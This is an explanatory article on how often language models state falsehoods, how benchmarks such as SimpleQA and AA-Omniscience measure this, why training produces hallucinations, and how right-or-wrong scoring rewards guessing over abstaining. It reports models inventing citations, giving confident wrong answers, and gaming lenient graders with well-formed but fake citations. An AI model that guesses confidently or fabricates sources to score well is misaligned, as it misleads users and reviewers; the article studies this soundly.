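# The factual reliability of language models and the human review of their output

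## What counts as a factual error by a language model, and how is it measured?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to answer questions, summarise documents and draft emails, court filings and other writing. Much of the output is correct, but some is false. The false sentences tend to have the same grammar, tone and apparent precision as the true ones, so readers cannot easily tell them apart by style. Researchers call such an error a hallucination, meaning a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact.

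The usual safeguard is draft review, in which a person checks and corrects a model's output before anyone uses it. The model saves the work of writing, and the reviewer, who can consult other evidence, is responsible for the result. How much the reviewer has to correct depends on the model's error rate, which varies greatly with what counts as an error and which questions the model is asked.

### How a model produces an answer

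Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, a model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the calculation again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product of many small predictions, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, write in this form:

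P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". In a made-up example, after the words "The capital of Australia is", a model might assign a probability of 0.95 to "Canberra" and 0.03 to "Sydney". The software usually picks the next word with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. No step checks the finished sentence against a record of facts.

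The probabilities come from training. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey by Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), describes the standard pattern, in which developers train a large network on a massive and varied body of data, then adapt it to particular uses. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. The pretrained model can continue almost any passage but makes a poor assistant, since a plausible continuation of a question may be another question. The later stages, called post-training, turn it into an assistant by rewarding preferred answers.

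A model works closed-book when it answers only from what it learned in training. With retrieval, software fetches web pages or documents and adds them to the model's input along with the question. The input then contains the relevant facts, but the model still generates its answer token by token, and the answer can differ from what the documents say.

### False statements, unfaithful statements and invented sources

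People say that a model "got it wrong" in at least three situations. In the simplest, the model says something false about the world. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots in November 2025 what the abbreviation PGGB stands for, each gave a different wrong answer. One of them answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth".

A statement can also contradict a document that the user supplied. If a lease requires sixty days' notice and the model's summary gives thirty, the summary is unfaithful, even if most leases require thirty. A model can also invent a source for a correct statement, for example by attributing a real rule of law to a judgment that no court ever gave. The citation is a hallucination, even though the rule itself would pass a fact-check. Kalai and colleagues note that references to books and articles have been a prominent source of hallucinations.

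An output can be faithful to its source and still be false. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) examined biographies written by PerplexityAI, a search-based system, and found one claiming that a 2014 film had brought its maker "various" awards for a debut director. Wikipedia contained the same sentence, but it also contained a table that correctly showed only one award. The study also found that citations gave readers almost no indication of whether a sentence was supported. Citations accompanied 36.0% of the sentences that Wikipedia supported and 37.6% of those it did not. These figures describe a system from 2023, but it remains true that a citation alone does not show that a sentence is correct.

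### Accuracy, hallucination rate, net score and calibration

The simplest measurements use questions with one known answer. A grader marks each response as correct, wrong, or an abstention, meaning that the model declines to answer or says it does not know. Three measures follow from these counts.

Accuracy is the share of all questions, including abstentions, that the model answers correctly. The net score is the percentage answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. It runs from −100 to 100, and abstentions count as zero. The hallucination rate is wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports all three. It also has a grade for partially correct answers, which lower accuracy but do not count as wrong.

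Suppose two models each face the same 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 65 |
| Wrong | 10 | 35 |
| Abstained | 30 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 65% |
| Net score | 50 | 30 |
| Hallucination rate | 25% (10 of 40) | 100% (35 of 35) |
| Share of answers given that are wrong | 14% (10 of 70) | 35% (35 of 100) |

Model B is more accurate, but model A does better on every other measure. Which one a user should choose depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) suggest including that harm in the score by giving one point for a correct answer, nothing for an abstention, and subtracting a penalty p for a wrong answer. Model A then scores 60 − 10p and model B scores 65 − 35p. The two are level at p = 0.2, so B is the better choice only for a user who thinks a wrong answer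 does less than a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. The net score uses p = 1. At p = 9, a model must get at least nine in ten of its attempted answers right to avoid a negative score. A scores −30 and B scores −250, so a user would do better using neither.

Real models have also ranked differently on accuracy and net score. In results that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 38.2% of questions right and 60.8% wrong, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong. GPT-4o was nine points ahead on accuracy but fifteen points behind on net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong), at about −23 against −7.

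The hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Its name makes it easy to mistake for the share of all answers that are wrong. A model that got 99 questions right and one wrong, and never abstained, would have a hallucination rate of 100%. A model with a low rate can still give more wrong answers than right ones. In the launch results of Jackson and colleagues, Anthropic's small model Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lowest hallucination rates, 26%, and an accuracy of 16%. It failed to answer 84 of every 100 questions correctly, and 26% of those is about 22 wrong answers, compared with 16 right ones. Its hallucination rate was low because it often abstained.

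The net score can also produce odd results. A program that abstained from every question would score zero, and Jackson and colleagues point out that this would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested. No model came close to abstaining from every question, but the example is a good reason to read the net score alongside accuracy.

Calibration is a separate measure of how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues use the analogy of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Wei and colleagues tested calibration by asking models for a best guess and a confidence percentage, then comparing the percentages with actual accuracy. They also asked each question 100 times and checked whether more frequent answers were more often right. The stated percentages were consistently too high. Answer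 frequency matched accuracy better, and for OpenAI's o1-preview it roughly equalled the chance of being correct. A model can be well calibrated without knowing much. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is calibrated by this measure but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be rainy.

### Short questions with one answer

SimpleQA, the test that Wei and colleagues built at OpenAI, contains 4,326 questions, such as which US television station first showed a certain Canadian reality series. Human trainers wrote the questions, each of which had to have a single indisputable answer that would not change over time. For example, a question had to ask "in which city did they meet" rather than "where did they meet". A second trainer answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and the team kept the question only if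 the two answers matched and their sources came from at least two different websites.

The team then had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the questions as a check. An automatic grader marked 56 of these answers as wrong. On inspection, 15 of them were right, 13 were the trainer's mistakes, and 28 resulted from faults in the data, such as reputable sources that disagree about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. Wei and colleagues therefore estimated that around 3% of the questions were faulty. This matters little when the best model scores 43%, as it did in 2024, but much more once scores exceed 90%, because an answer marked wrong may then be due to a fault in the key.

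AA-Omniscience tests knowledge that is more useful in professional work. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Software built on OpenAI's GPT-5 drew the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or discarded those that were ambiguous or too easy. Models answer closed-book, with instructions that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, so it is fair to score abstention. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that using one company's model to write the questions could favour that company's models. The material also leans towards English-speaking countries.

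Both tests use another language model to grade responses. This works well on short answers. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with two of the grades. The rules that the grader follows are a harder problem. AA-Omniscience marks "1.5" as incorrect where the key has "1.5.0", in a question about which version of a programming library introduced a feature. Hedged answers are more of a problem. In one example from AA-Omniscience's grading instructions, a response says it doesn't know who devised a thought experiment, then names two candidates, one of them right. The instructions count this as an abstention. SimpleQA's rules mark any contradiction of the key as incorrect "even if the contradiction is hedged", so the same response would probably count as wrong there. Small choices like these change how many responses count as wrong and how many as abstentions, which changes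 the hallucination rate and net score.

### Long answers, split into claims

Most people ask chatbots for explanations and reports rather than single facts, and one such answer can contain dozens of facts, some true and some false. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. Marking a whole answer right or wrong would lose most of the information about which of its facts are true.

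FActScore, a method developed by Min and colleagues, breaks an answer into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checks each one against a chosen source. An answer's score is the share of its facts that the source supports, and a model's score is the average over the answers it gave. In the original study, annotators checked biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia, and ChatGPT scored 58%. Human checking was expensive, at about four dollars a biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, whose best variants came within two percentage points of the human scores. An automatic score can be close to the human one even when some verdicts on single facts are wrong. One of these variants judged single facts less accurately than a rival that used ChatGPT as judge, but its score stayed close because it wrongly accepted about as many facts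 as it wrongly rejected.

FActScore does not penalize omissions, so short, cautious answers score well. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that gets its facts right but leaves out how she became queen. The calculation also excludes abstentions.

Later methods try to fix this and to work beyond biographies. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes SAFE, which uses a language model to split an answer into facts and then searches the web for each one. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, *VERISCORE*, 2024) also searches the web, but first discards statements that nobody could check, such as opinions and advice. If an answer contains T claims and the search results support S of them, precision is S/T and coverage is S/K, capped at 1, where K is a typical number of supported claims for that kind of task. The score is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, which stays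 low if either is low. With K at 20, an answer with 15 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.75. An answer with five claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 but a coverage of 0.25, so it scores 0.40.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tested VeriScore's automatic verdicts in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* Two of them labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing VeriScore's output. They agreed with each other on only 78% of the claims. Within that group, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Because both labellers found support for so many of the rejected claims, Amatya and colleagues conclude that VeriScore's precision figures are, if anything, too low.

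The choice of evidence had a larger effect. When Amatya and colleagues checked biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web results, precision fell by about twenty points for models that answered at length, and the ranking of the models changed. Discarding true but irrelevant claims lowered precision by another 4 to 15 points, depending on the task and the model. These results all come from variants of one small open model, so the exact sizes of the effects may not hold for other models. Even so, a figure such as "62% factual" means little unless the source used to check the claims is named.

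Wei and colleagues leave open whether performance on short-answer tests predicts performance on long answers, and there is some reason to doubt that it does. Min and colleagues found that facts late in an answer were markedly less reliable than facts near its beginning, an effect that a one-line answer cannot show. Song and colleagues found that even among long-form tasks, a model's score on one, such as writing biographies, does not necessarily predict its score on another.

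### Faithfulness to a supplied document

When a model's claims are graded against a supplied document, the grader ignores whether they are true in general. The grading instructions printed in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) require a "No" for any claim that contradicts the supplied text or adds information not found there, whether or not it is true.

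Some recent tests measure factual errors in professional work. In Artificial Analysis' Harvey LAB-AA, models draft legal documents for 120 private tasks, and three language models judge each draft against a list of requirements. According to the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, the current version of Harvey LAB-AA also compares each draft with the source documents, and a draft that meets every requirement but contains a material hallucination gets no credit. MLCR-AA tests answers about long medical records. An answer passes if at least two of three judges find it complete and free of claims that contradict the record.

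Such tests cannot catch an error in the document itself, and in some similar tests the judge never sees the source documents. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that in GDP.pdf, where models answer questions about long professional documents, the judge sees only the answer and one criterion at a time. It would therefore miss an invented detail that no criterion mentions. In AA-Briefcase, the same firm's test of business projects, the judge has no access to the cited files, so it has instructions to assess citations by whether they are "present, specific, and well-formed". A well-formed citation of a passage that does not exist could pass that check.

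### Hard questions, saturation and harm

These scores don't estimate how often a chatbot misleads its users in ordinary use. The trainers who wrote SimpleQA's questions saw four responses from OpenAI models to each draft question and could keep it only if at least one response was wrong. AA-Omniscience also filters its questions for difficulty. This helps to tell strong models apart, since a question that every model answers correctly doesn't show any difference between them. But a model that gives wrong answers to 30% of the questions on such a test may be wrong far less often about common matters, or more often in a specialism that the test does not cover.

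A test can also become saturated, meaning that the leading models score so high that it no longer distinguishes them. SimpleQA replaced older question sets that were saturated, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that tests meant to stay challenging for years now saturate in months. Artificial Analysis replaced the first version of AA-Omniscience after less than a year. For the new version, issued in October 2026 with 3,000 questions, it removed the saturated questions and the 600 it had made public, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the new question set and not to any decline in the models. Combining scores from the two versions in one series would therefore show a false drop in reliability.

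Finally, nearly all these measures treat every error alike. FActScore gives each atomic fact equal weight, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as a wrong cause of death. The net score subtracts one point whether the error concerns a drug dose or an album's release date. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a made-up capacity limit for a lift, and add that the direction of an error can matter too, since overstating the limit is the dangerous mistake. Harvey LAB-AA's rule about material hallucinations is one of the few attempts to account for severity, but it uses a single threshold. An invention judged material forfeits all credit for the task, while any other carries no penalty.

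## Why does training on text lead a model to state falsehoods?

A language model would produce some false statements even if every sentence it learned from were true. Pretraining rewards a model for assigning high probability to text like its training data, and false sentences can closely resemble true ones. "She was born on 3 May" and "She was born on 4 May" are equally good English, and if the woman's birthday wasn't in the training data, the model has no basis for assigning either a higher probability.

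Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) turned this observation into a theorem in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and a revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Any language model can be used to judge whether a given statement is valid, and the theorem shows that the model's error rate on this task sets a lower bound on the share of falsehoods it generates.

### The reduction to classification

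The theorem assumes a finite set of plausible texts, each of which is either valid or an error. "I don't know" counts as valid. It also assumes that the training text contains no errors. This is unrealistic, but mistakes in real training data should only raise the model's error rate.

Next comes a test. Half of its items come from the training distribution, so they are all valid, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. The model's own probabilities do the classifying. If the model gives a text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the text counts as valid, and otherwise it counts as an error. The theorem is then:

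err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error, and err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of test items that the classifier gets wrong. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid texts and errors, so |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates for each right one. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model generates a text above the threshold and how often such a text occurs in the training distribution.

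The proof covers the two ways the classifier can fail, which are accepting an error and rejecting a valid text. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, and the classifier accepts it only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates any accepted error at least twice as often as it comes up in the test. The classifier rejects a valid text if the model gives it a probability at or below that threshold. Suppose such texts make up 20% of the training distribution. A model with a small δ must then also put about 20% of its own probability on texts below the threshold. Little of this can fall on valid texts, since there are at most |V| of them with a probability of at most 1/|E| each, so most of it falls on errors. Adding the two cases gives the inequality.

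In a made-up example, each training statement gives the birthday of one of 1,000 people, chosen at random. A model has learned 800 of the birthdays and gives a random date for the other 200 people, so about 19.9% of its statements are false. Used as a classifier, the model accepts the 800 true statements it has learned and rejects every statement about the other 200 people, including 200 true ones. Those 200 are a fifth of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 10%. |V|/|E| is about 0.3%, and δ is zero because the learned birthdays make up 80% of both the training distribution and the model's output. The bound is therefore 2 × 10% − 0.3% − 0, or 19.7%, just below the actual error rate.

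The theorem allows for models that never state a falsehood. A program that recites only the 800 birthdays it knows makes no errors. It has the same err_iiv of 10%, but its δ is 20%, because the learned birthdays make up all of its output and only 80% of the training distribution, so the bound falls below zero. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) check two other cases in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai. A model that always answers "I don't know" never errs, but its δ is close to 1. A model that matches the training distribution perfectly has no miscalibration and no errors, and is also a nearly perfect classifier.

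### Why pretraining produces calibrated models

The theorem is only useful if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. Standard pretraining minimizes a loss, the average of −log p̂(x), where p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives to a piece of training text x. Kalai and colleagues consider what happens to this loss when the probability of every text above the threshold is multiplied by some factor and all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. They show that the slope of the loss with respect to this factor, measured where the factor equals 1, is exactly δ in size. If δ isn't zero, a small change in the factor would lower the loss, and good training should already have made that simple adjustment.

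The same objective rules out the reciting program, which gives zero probability to 200 true statements and would have infinite loss the first time one of them appeared. To predict text well, a model has to spread some probability over the possible dates of birthdays it does not know, and nearly all of those dates are wrong.

Post-training changes the objective. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues reproduces OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. Worse calibration, as measured by δ, is not necessarily bad. An assistant that says "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in its training text has a large δ, yet its estimates of its own accuracy may be very good. The theorem therefore sets no minimum error rate for a finished chatbot. Post-training could in principle remove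 the errors, and it has not done so partly because most tests reward guessing.

### Facts that appear only once

A model trained on enough text can tell "greetings" from "greatings" because correct spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, so a model can learn one only if it appears in the training data. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound that depends on the singleton rate, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training statements.

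The singleton rate matters because it estimates how much the model has never seen, a result that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the statements in a large random sample concern people who come up only once, then about 20% of further statements from the same source will concern people who are not in the sample at all. Kalai and colleagues complete the argument in the supplement to the *Nature* paper. Training cannot depend on an answer that is missing from the data, so the proof can treat that answer as if it were drawn at random after training. On such questions, any classifier will fail the is-it-valid test half the time on average. These errors amount to half the unseen share, and doubling them, as the first theorem requires, gives the whole share.

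With N training statements and a singleton rate sr, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The second term comes from |V|/|E|. Each question c has two valid responses, the right answer and an abstention, and |E_c| is the number of wrong answers. For birthdays, the term is therefore 2/364, or about 0.5%. The third term allows for bad luck in sampling and shrinks as the training set grows. The constants are the same in the preprint and in *Nature*. With a singleton rate of 20%, the bound is as follows.

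| Training statements (N) | Sampling term | Lower bound on false output, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3% | below zero, so no information |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2% | 19.3% |

For 100 million statements, the lower bound on the error rate is 20 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 18%, minus any miscalibration. The theorem also shows that a simple calibrated algorithm, which memorizes every answer it sees and guesses evenly when it has seen none, is wrong at most about 20.1% of the time in this example. The singleton rate is therefore close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

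The 20% is an illustration, since nobody has published a count of singletons in the training data of a commercial model. Comparing kinds of fact is more informative. The capitals of countries appear often, so their singleton rate is about zero and the bound allows for a model that never gets one wrong. Models rarely get them wrong, while the birthday of a private person may appear only once, in an obituary.

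### Testing the singleton rate

The main experimental test so far is Miao and Kearns's *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), published in *PNAS* in February 2026. Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which generate each item based only on the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 statements about films, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They controlled how often each statement was repeated, then had every model generate 10,000 statements. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%, roughly in a straight line.

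That is half the slope one might expect from the bound, but it is still consistent with the theorem because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns used the inequality as a guide rather than trying to check it exactly, since the size of the effect changed with the type of model and data. Their result is much stronger evidence for the direction of the relationship than for its size.

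Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small transformers, two T5 models and two GPT-2 models, on synthetic biographies with singleton rates between 15.5% and 99.8%. Fewer singletons again meant fewer false statements. They also deliberately made models miscalibrated by repeating some training examples. For T5-small, at a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training cut the share of false statements by roughly 40%. This fits the theorem, which implies that a model can get below the singleton rate only by giving up calibration.

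In the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, repetition late in training made hallucination worse. Repetition at the start reduced it by 8–10%, and doing both had little or no effect in any of the models. The theorem does not explain why timing should matter. All four models are tiny and old by current standards. Two of the theory's authors, Kalai and Vempala, were the paper's reviewers.

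### Letter counting, bad data and trick questions

The singleton account does not easily explain why models have often invented scholarly references. Published work gets mentioned on web pages, in CVs and in other papers, so few references should be singletons. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the models themselves cause these errors, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. In learning theory, this is error from a poor model rather than from missing data.

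A model can state falsehoods because of how it processes text, even when it isn't missing any facts. Letter counting is the clearest example. The preprint reports asking DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1, but the model answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, and two other companies' assistants gave answers as high as 7. The model receives the word as tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word one letter at a time and got it right. An older example is the trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. It cannot determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the "she" or "he" came too early in the sentence. On a balanced pair of such sentences, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text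 it trains on.

Training data also contain falsehoods, and a model that imitates its data will repeat some of them. Post-training has reduced errors of this kind, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Other errors come from questions unlike the training text. Some models get "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" wrong, perhaps because the training text rarely contains this exact version of a familiar riddle. Finally, no program could work out the answers to some questions in a reasonable time, such as the contents of a well-encrypted message, so the only sensible reply is "I don't know."

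### Errors about facts the model knows

A model can also get a fact wrong after learning it. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is common in at least one setting. They wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out, and the model had to pick the other. They used separate questions to check whether the model knew the deciding facts. None of the models could search the web.

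Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning, although Gemini had helped write the questions and may have had an advantage. Claude Sonnet 4.6, on its low reasoning setting, answered both checking questions correctly for 76% of the items but picked the wrong scientist in 19% of those. These mistakes made up 61% of all its errors. In each of the eight model settings, at most 5.5% of errors were on items where the model had failed both checks. When Hu and colleagues put the two scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight settings made no errors.

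Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to strong associations from pretraining that override the fact that decides the answer. A model might associate relativity so strongly with Einstein that it names him even when the description says the physicist did *not* formulate the theory. The researchers could not inspect the training data, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, so a simple preference for famous names does not explain the results.

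*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) also found errors that rarity cannot explain. In LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model, one class of hallucinations occurred mainly on popular subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views. People often ask about popular subjects, so these hallucinations could make up a substantial part of the errors users see. The singleton bound is compatible with these findings because it is only a minimum, but counting rare facts would miss these errors.

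### Limited memory

A model has limited storage, so it may fail to retain even a fact that its training data repeat. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references and found that recall improved with model size and with the amount of training text on the topic. These two variables explained 60% of the variation in recall across 16 models from four families, and 74–94% within single families. This fits the idea that models get references wrong partly because they lack the capacity to store them.

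Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, derive the best strategy for a model that has seen every fact but has too little storage. The model's only task is to assign a confidence that a given claim is a fact. Under the usual training loss, the best strategy gives every fact the same high confidence, most false claims zero, and a fraction q of the false claims the same high confidence as the facts. Forgetting some facts, or becoming less confident about all of them, is not optimal. The best strategy takes log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact, so with 10 bits per fact, q is 1/1,024. If there are 364 false claims for every fact, the model will then accept about one falsehood for every three facts, and no confidence threshold can separate them.

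Guo and Li trained small transformers to recognize 15,145 random strings of letters. As predicted, the models rated a group of false strings as highly as real ones. They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a small pretrained model, on 10,000 real or made-up book identification numbers. The information it stored per fact was within 14–22% of the theoretical minimum for its error rates. Random strings are an extreme case, and in both experiments the models judged claims instead of writing answers. Still, the results make it harder to assume that a model can always detect when it lacks the relevant information.

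### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several papers claim to prove that no language model can avoid hallucination. The best-known proof, by Xu and colleagues in 2024, applies to every computer program, whatever its design or training. Suzuki, He and colleagues prove a stronger version in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025). They show that for some set of correct answers, every possible language model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

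The proof uses a diagonal argument. In outline, it numbers all possible programs and all possible questions, then defines the correct answers to question n as everything that the first n programs do *not* output in reply to it. Program 5 is then wrong on question 5 and every later question, and every other program is likewise wrong from its own number onwards. The "truth" in this proof is constructed to make every program fail, so it has little to do with birthdays or court cases. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) nevertheless draws a practical conclusion from Xu and colleagues' theorems, that the goal should be to reduce and manage hallucinations instead of eliminating them.

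Suzuki and colleagues think that such proofs explain nothing about the errors people meet in practice, because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability of being asked. If a model failed only on questions more than a million words long, it would fail on infinitely many and nobody would notice. They prove that, with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of a hallucination can be made as small as one likes, even though the model still fails on infinitely many questions. The proof assumes nothing about how the answers to different questions are related, so the training data would have to cover almost every question that users are likely to ask. It may never include a private person's birthday.

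Kalai and colleagues raise a simpler objection in their preprint, under the heading "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", meaning models that have had only pretraining. A system that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, answers "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "3 + 8" and never states a falsehood. The diagonal proof does not contradict this, because in that proof an abstention is wrong unless it is on the list of acceptable answers. Much of the dispute is about whether "I don't know" counts as a hallucination, which it does not under the definition used here.

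Other impossibility results depend on what else the model has to do. *Innovation* (2026) proves that a model which generates statements beyond its training data must hallucinate at a rate comparable to how often it does so. In that framework, a model can avoid hallucination entirely only by never going beyond the data. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies formal languages and proves that for any positive error rate there are collections of languages for which no algorithm can achieve a lower rate, even if it generates only a narrow part of the language. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) adds another impossibility theorem and observes that an earlier proof based on Gödel and Turing is really about the impossibility of checking every fact in real time.

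None of these results shows that a system free to abstain has to state falsehoods, but they do suggest that abstaining can have significant drawbacks. The database works because it stores a short list of answers exactly, and it is useless for anything else. A language model compresses a vast amount of text into limited memory, and Guo and Li show that a stricter threshold cannot improve the trade-off for such a model. To accept fewer false claims, the model needs more memory for facts or must reject more true claims.

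## Why do models guess confidently instead of saying they do not know?

Pretraining leaves a model prone to giving plausible false answers, but a finished chatbot could still say "I don't know" when it has no better answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that chatbots guess because most tests score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so developers who choose models by their test scores end up choosing ones that guess.

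### Guessing under right-or-wrong scoring

Under right-or-wrong scoring, a correct answer earns one point and anything else, including an abstention, earns zero. A guess therefore never scores worse than an abstention. Its average score equals its probability of being correct, so guessing scores better on average however small that probability is. For example, Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that answers "September 10" when asked for a birthday it does not know has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point.

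Two small OpenAI models show how this affects a ranking. When Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, o4-mini ranked higher on accuracy, with 20.6% of its answers correct to GPT-5-mini's 16.0%, measured across all questions. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong and abstained on only 2.6%, while GPT-5-mini got 20.8% wrong and abstained on 63.2%. The researchers then told both models to make their best guess every time. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, so its original score had been lower because it abstained more often. The extra guesses raised its share of correct answers by about 6 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by about 56. OpenAI's earlier figures for the two models differ somewhat but show the same pattern.

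Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from four prominent leaderboards to see how common this scoring is. The tests included graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics, software repairs and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Nine gave virtually no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. An "I don't know" might still receive only 3 or 4 points there because it is unhelpful, while a fair answer with factual errors could receive 5 or 6.

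### A penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

A test can discourage low-confidence guesses by deducting points for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses L points, a guess with probability c of being right earns c − (1 − c)L on average, which is positive only when c is greater than L/(1 + L). To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold t, the test should therefore set the penalty at t/(1 − t).

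| Answer only if confidence exceeds | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

If a model is 60% confident and a wrong answer loses 3 points, a guess is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain. At 80% confidence, a guess is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving t points for abstaining, where t is the confidence threshold (0.75 points for a threshold of 75%).

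Penalties for wrong answers are old, and some school examinations have used them. Kalai and colleagues make the new proposal of stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric, because no single penalty suits every use of a chatbot and a model cannot adjust to a penalty it is not given. Kalai's coauthor Santosh Vempala uses the term "behavioral calibration" for abstaining whenever confidence is below the target, whatever the target is.

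### The open-rubric experiment

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether a scoreboard would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. In this method, the model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer, and otherwise the model abstains. The researchers ran the test on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

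They ran each model with and without this check, first with no scoring rule in the question and then with a stated penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 for a wrong answer. Abstaining has no advantage when the penalty is 0, so in that case the model picked the better of its two answers. Each cell in the table below gives the result without the check and then with it. The wrong-answer column is calculated from the published accuracy and net scores.

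| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated (%) | Wrong answers, no rule stated (%) | Accuracy, penalty 0 stated (%) | Net score, penalty 1 stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

When no rule was stated, the check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude. But it also lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the rule was stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty.

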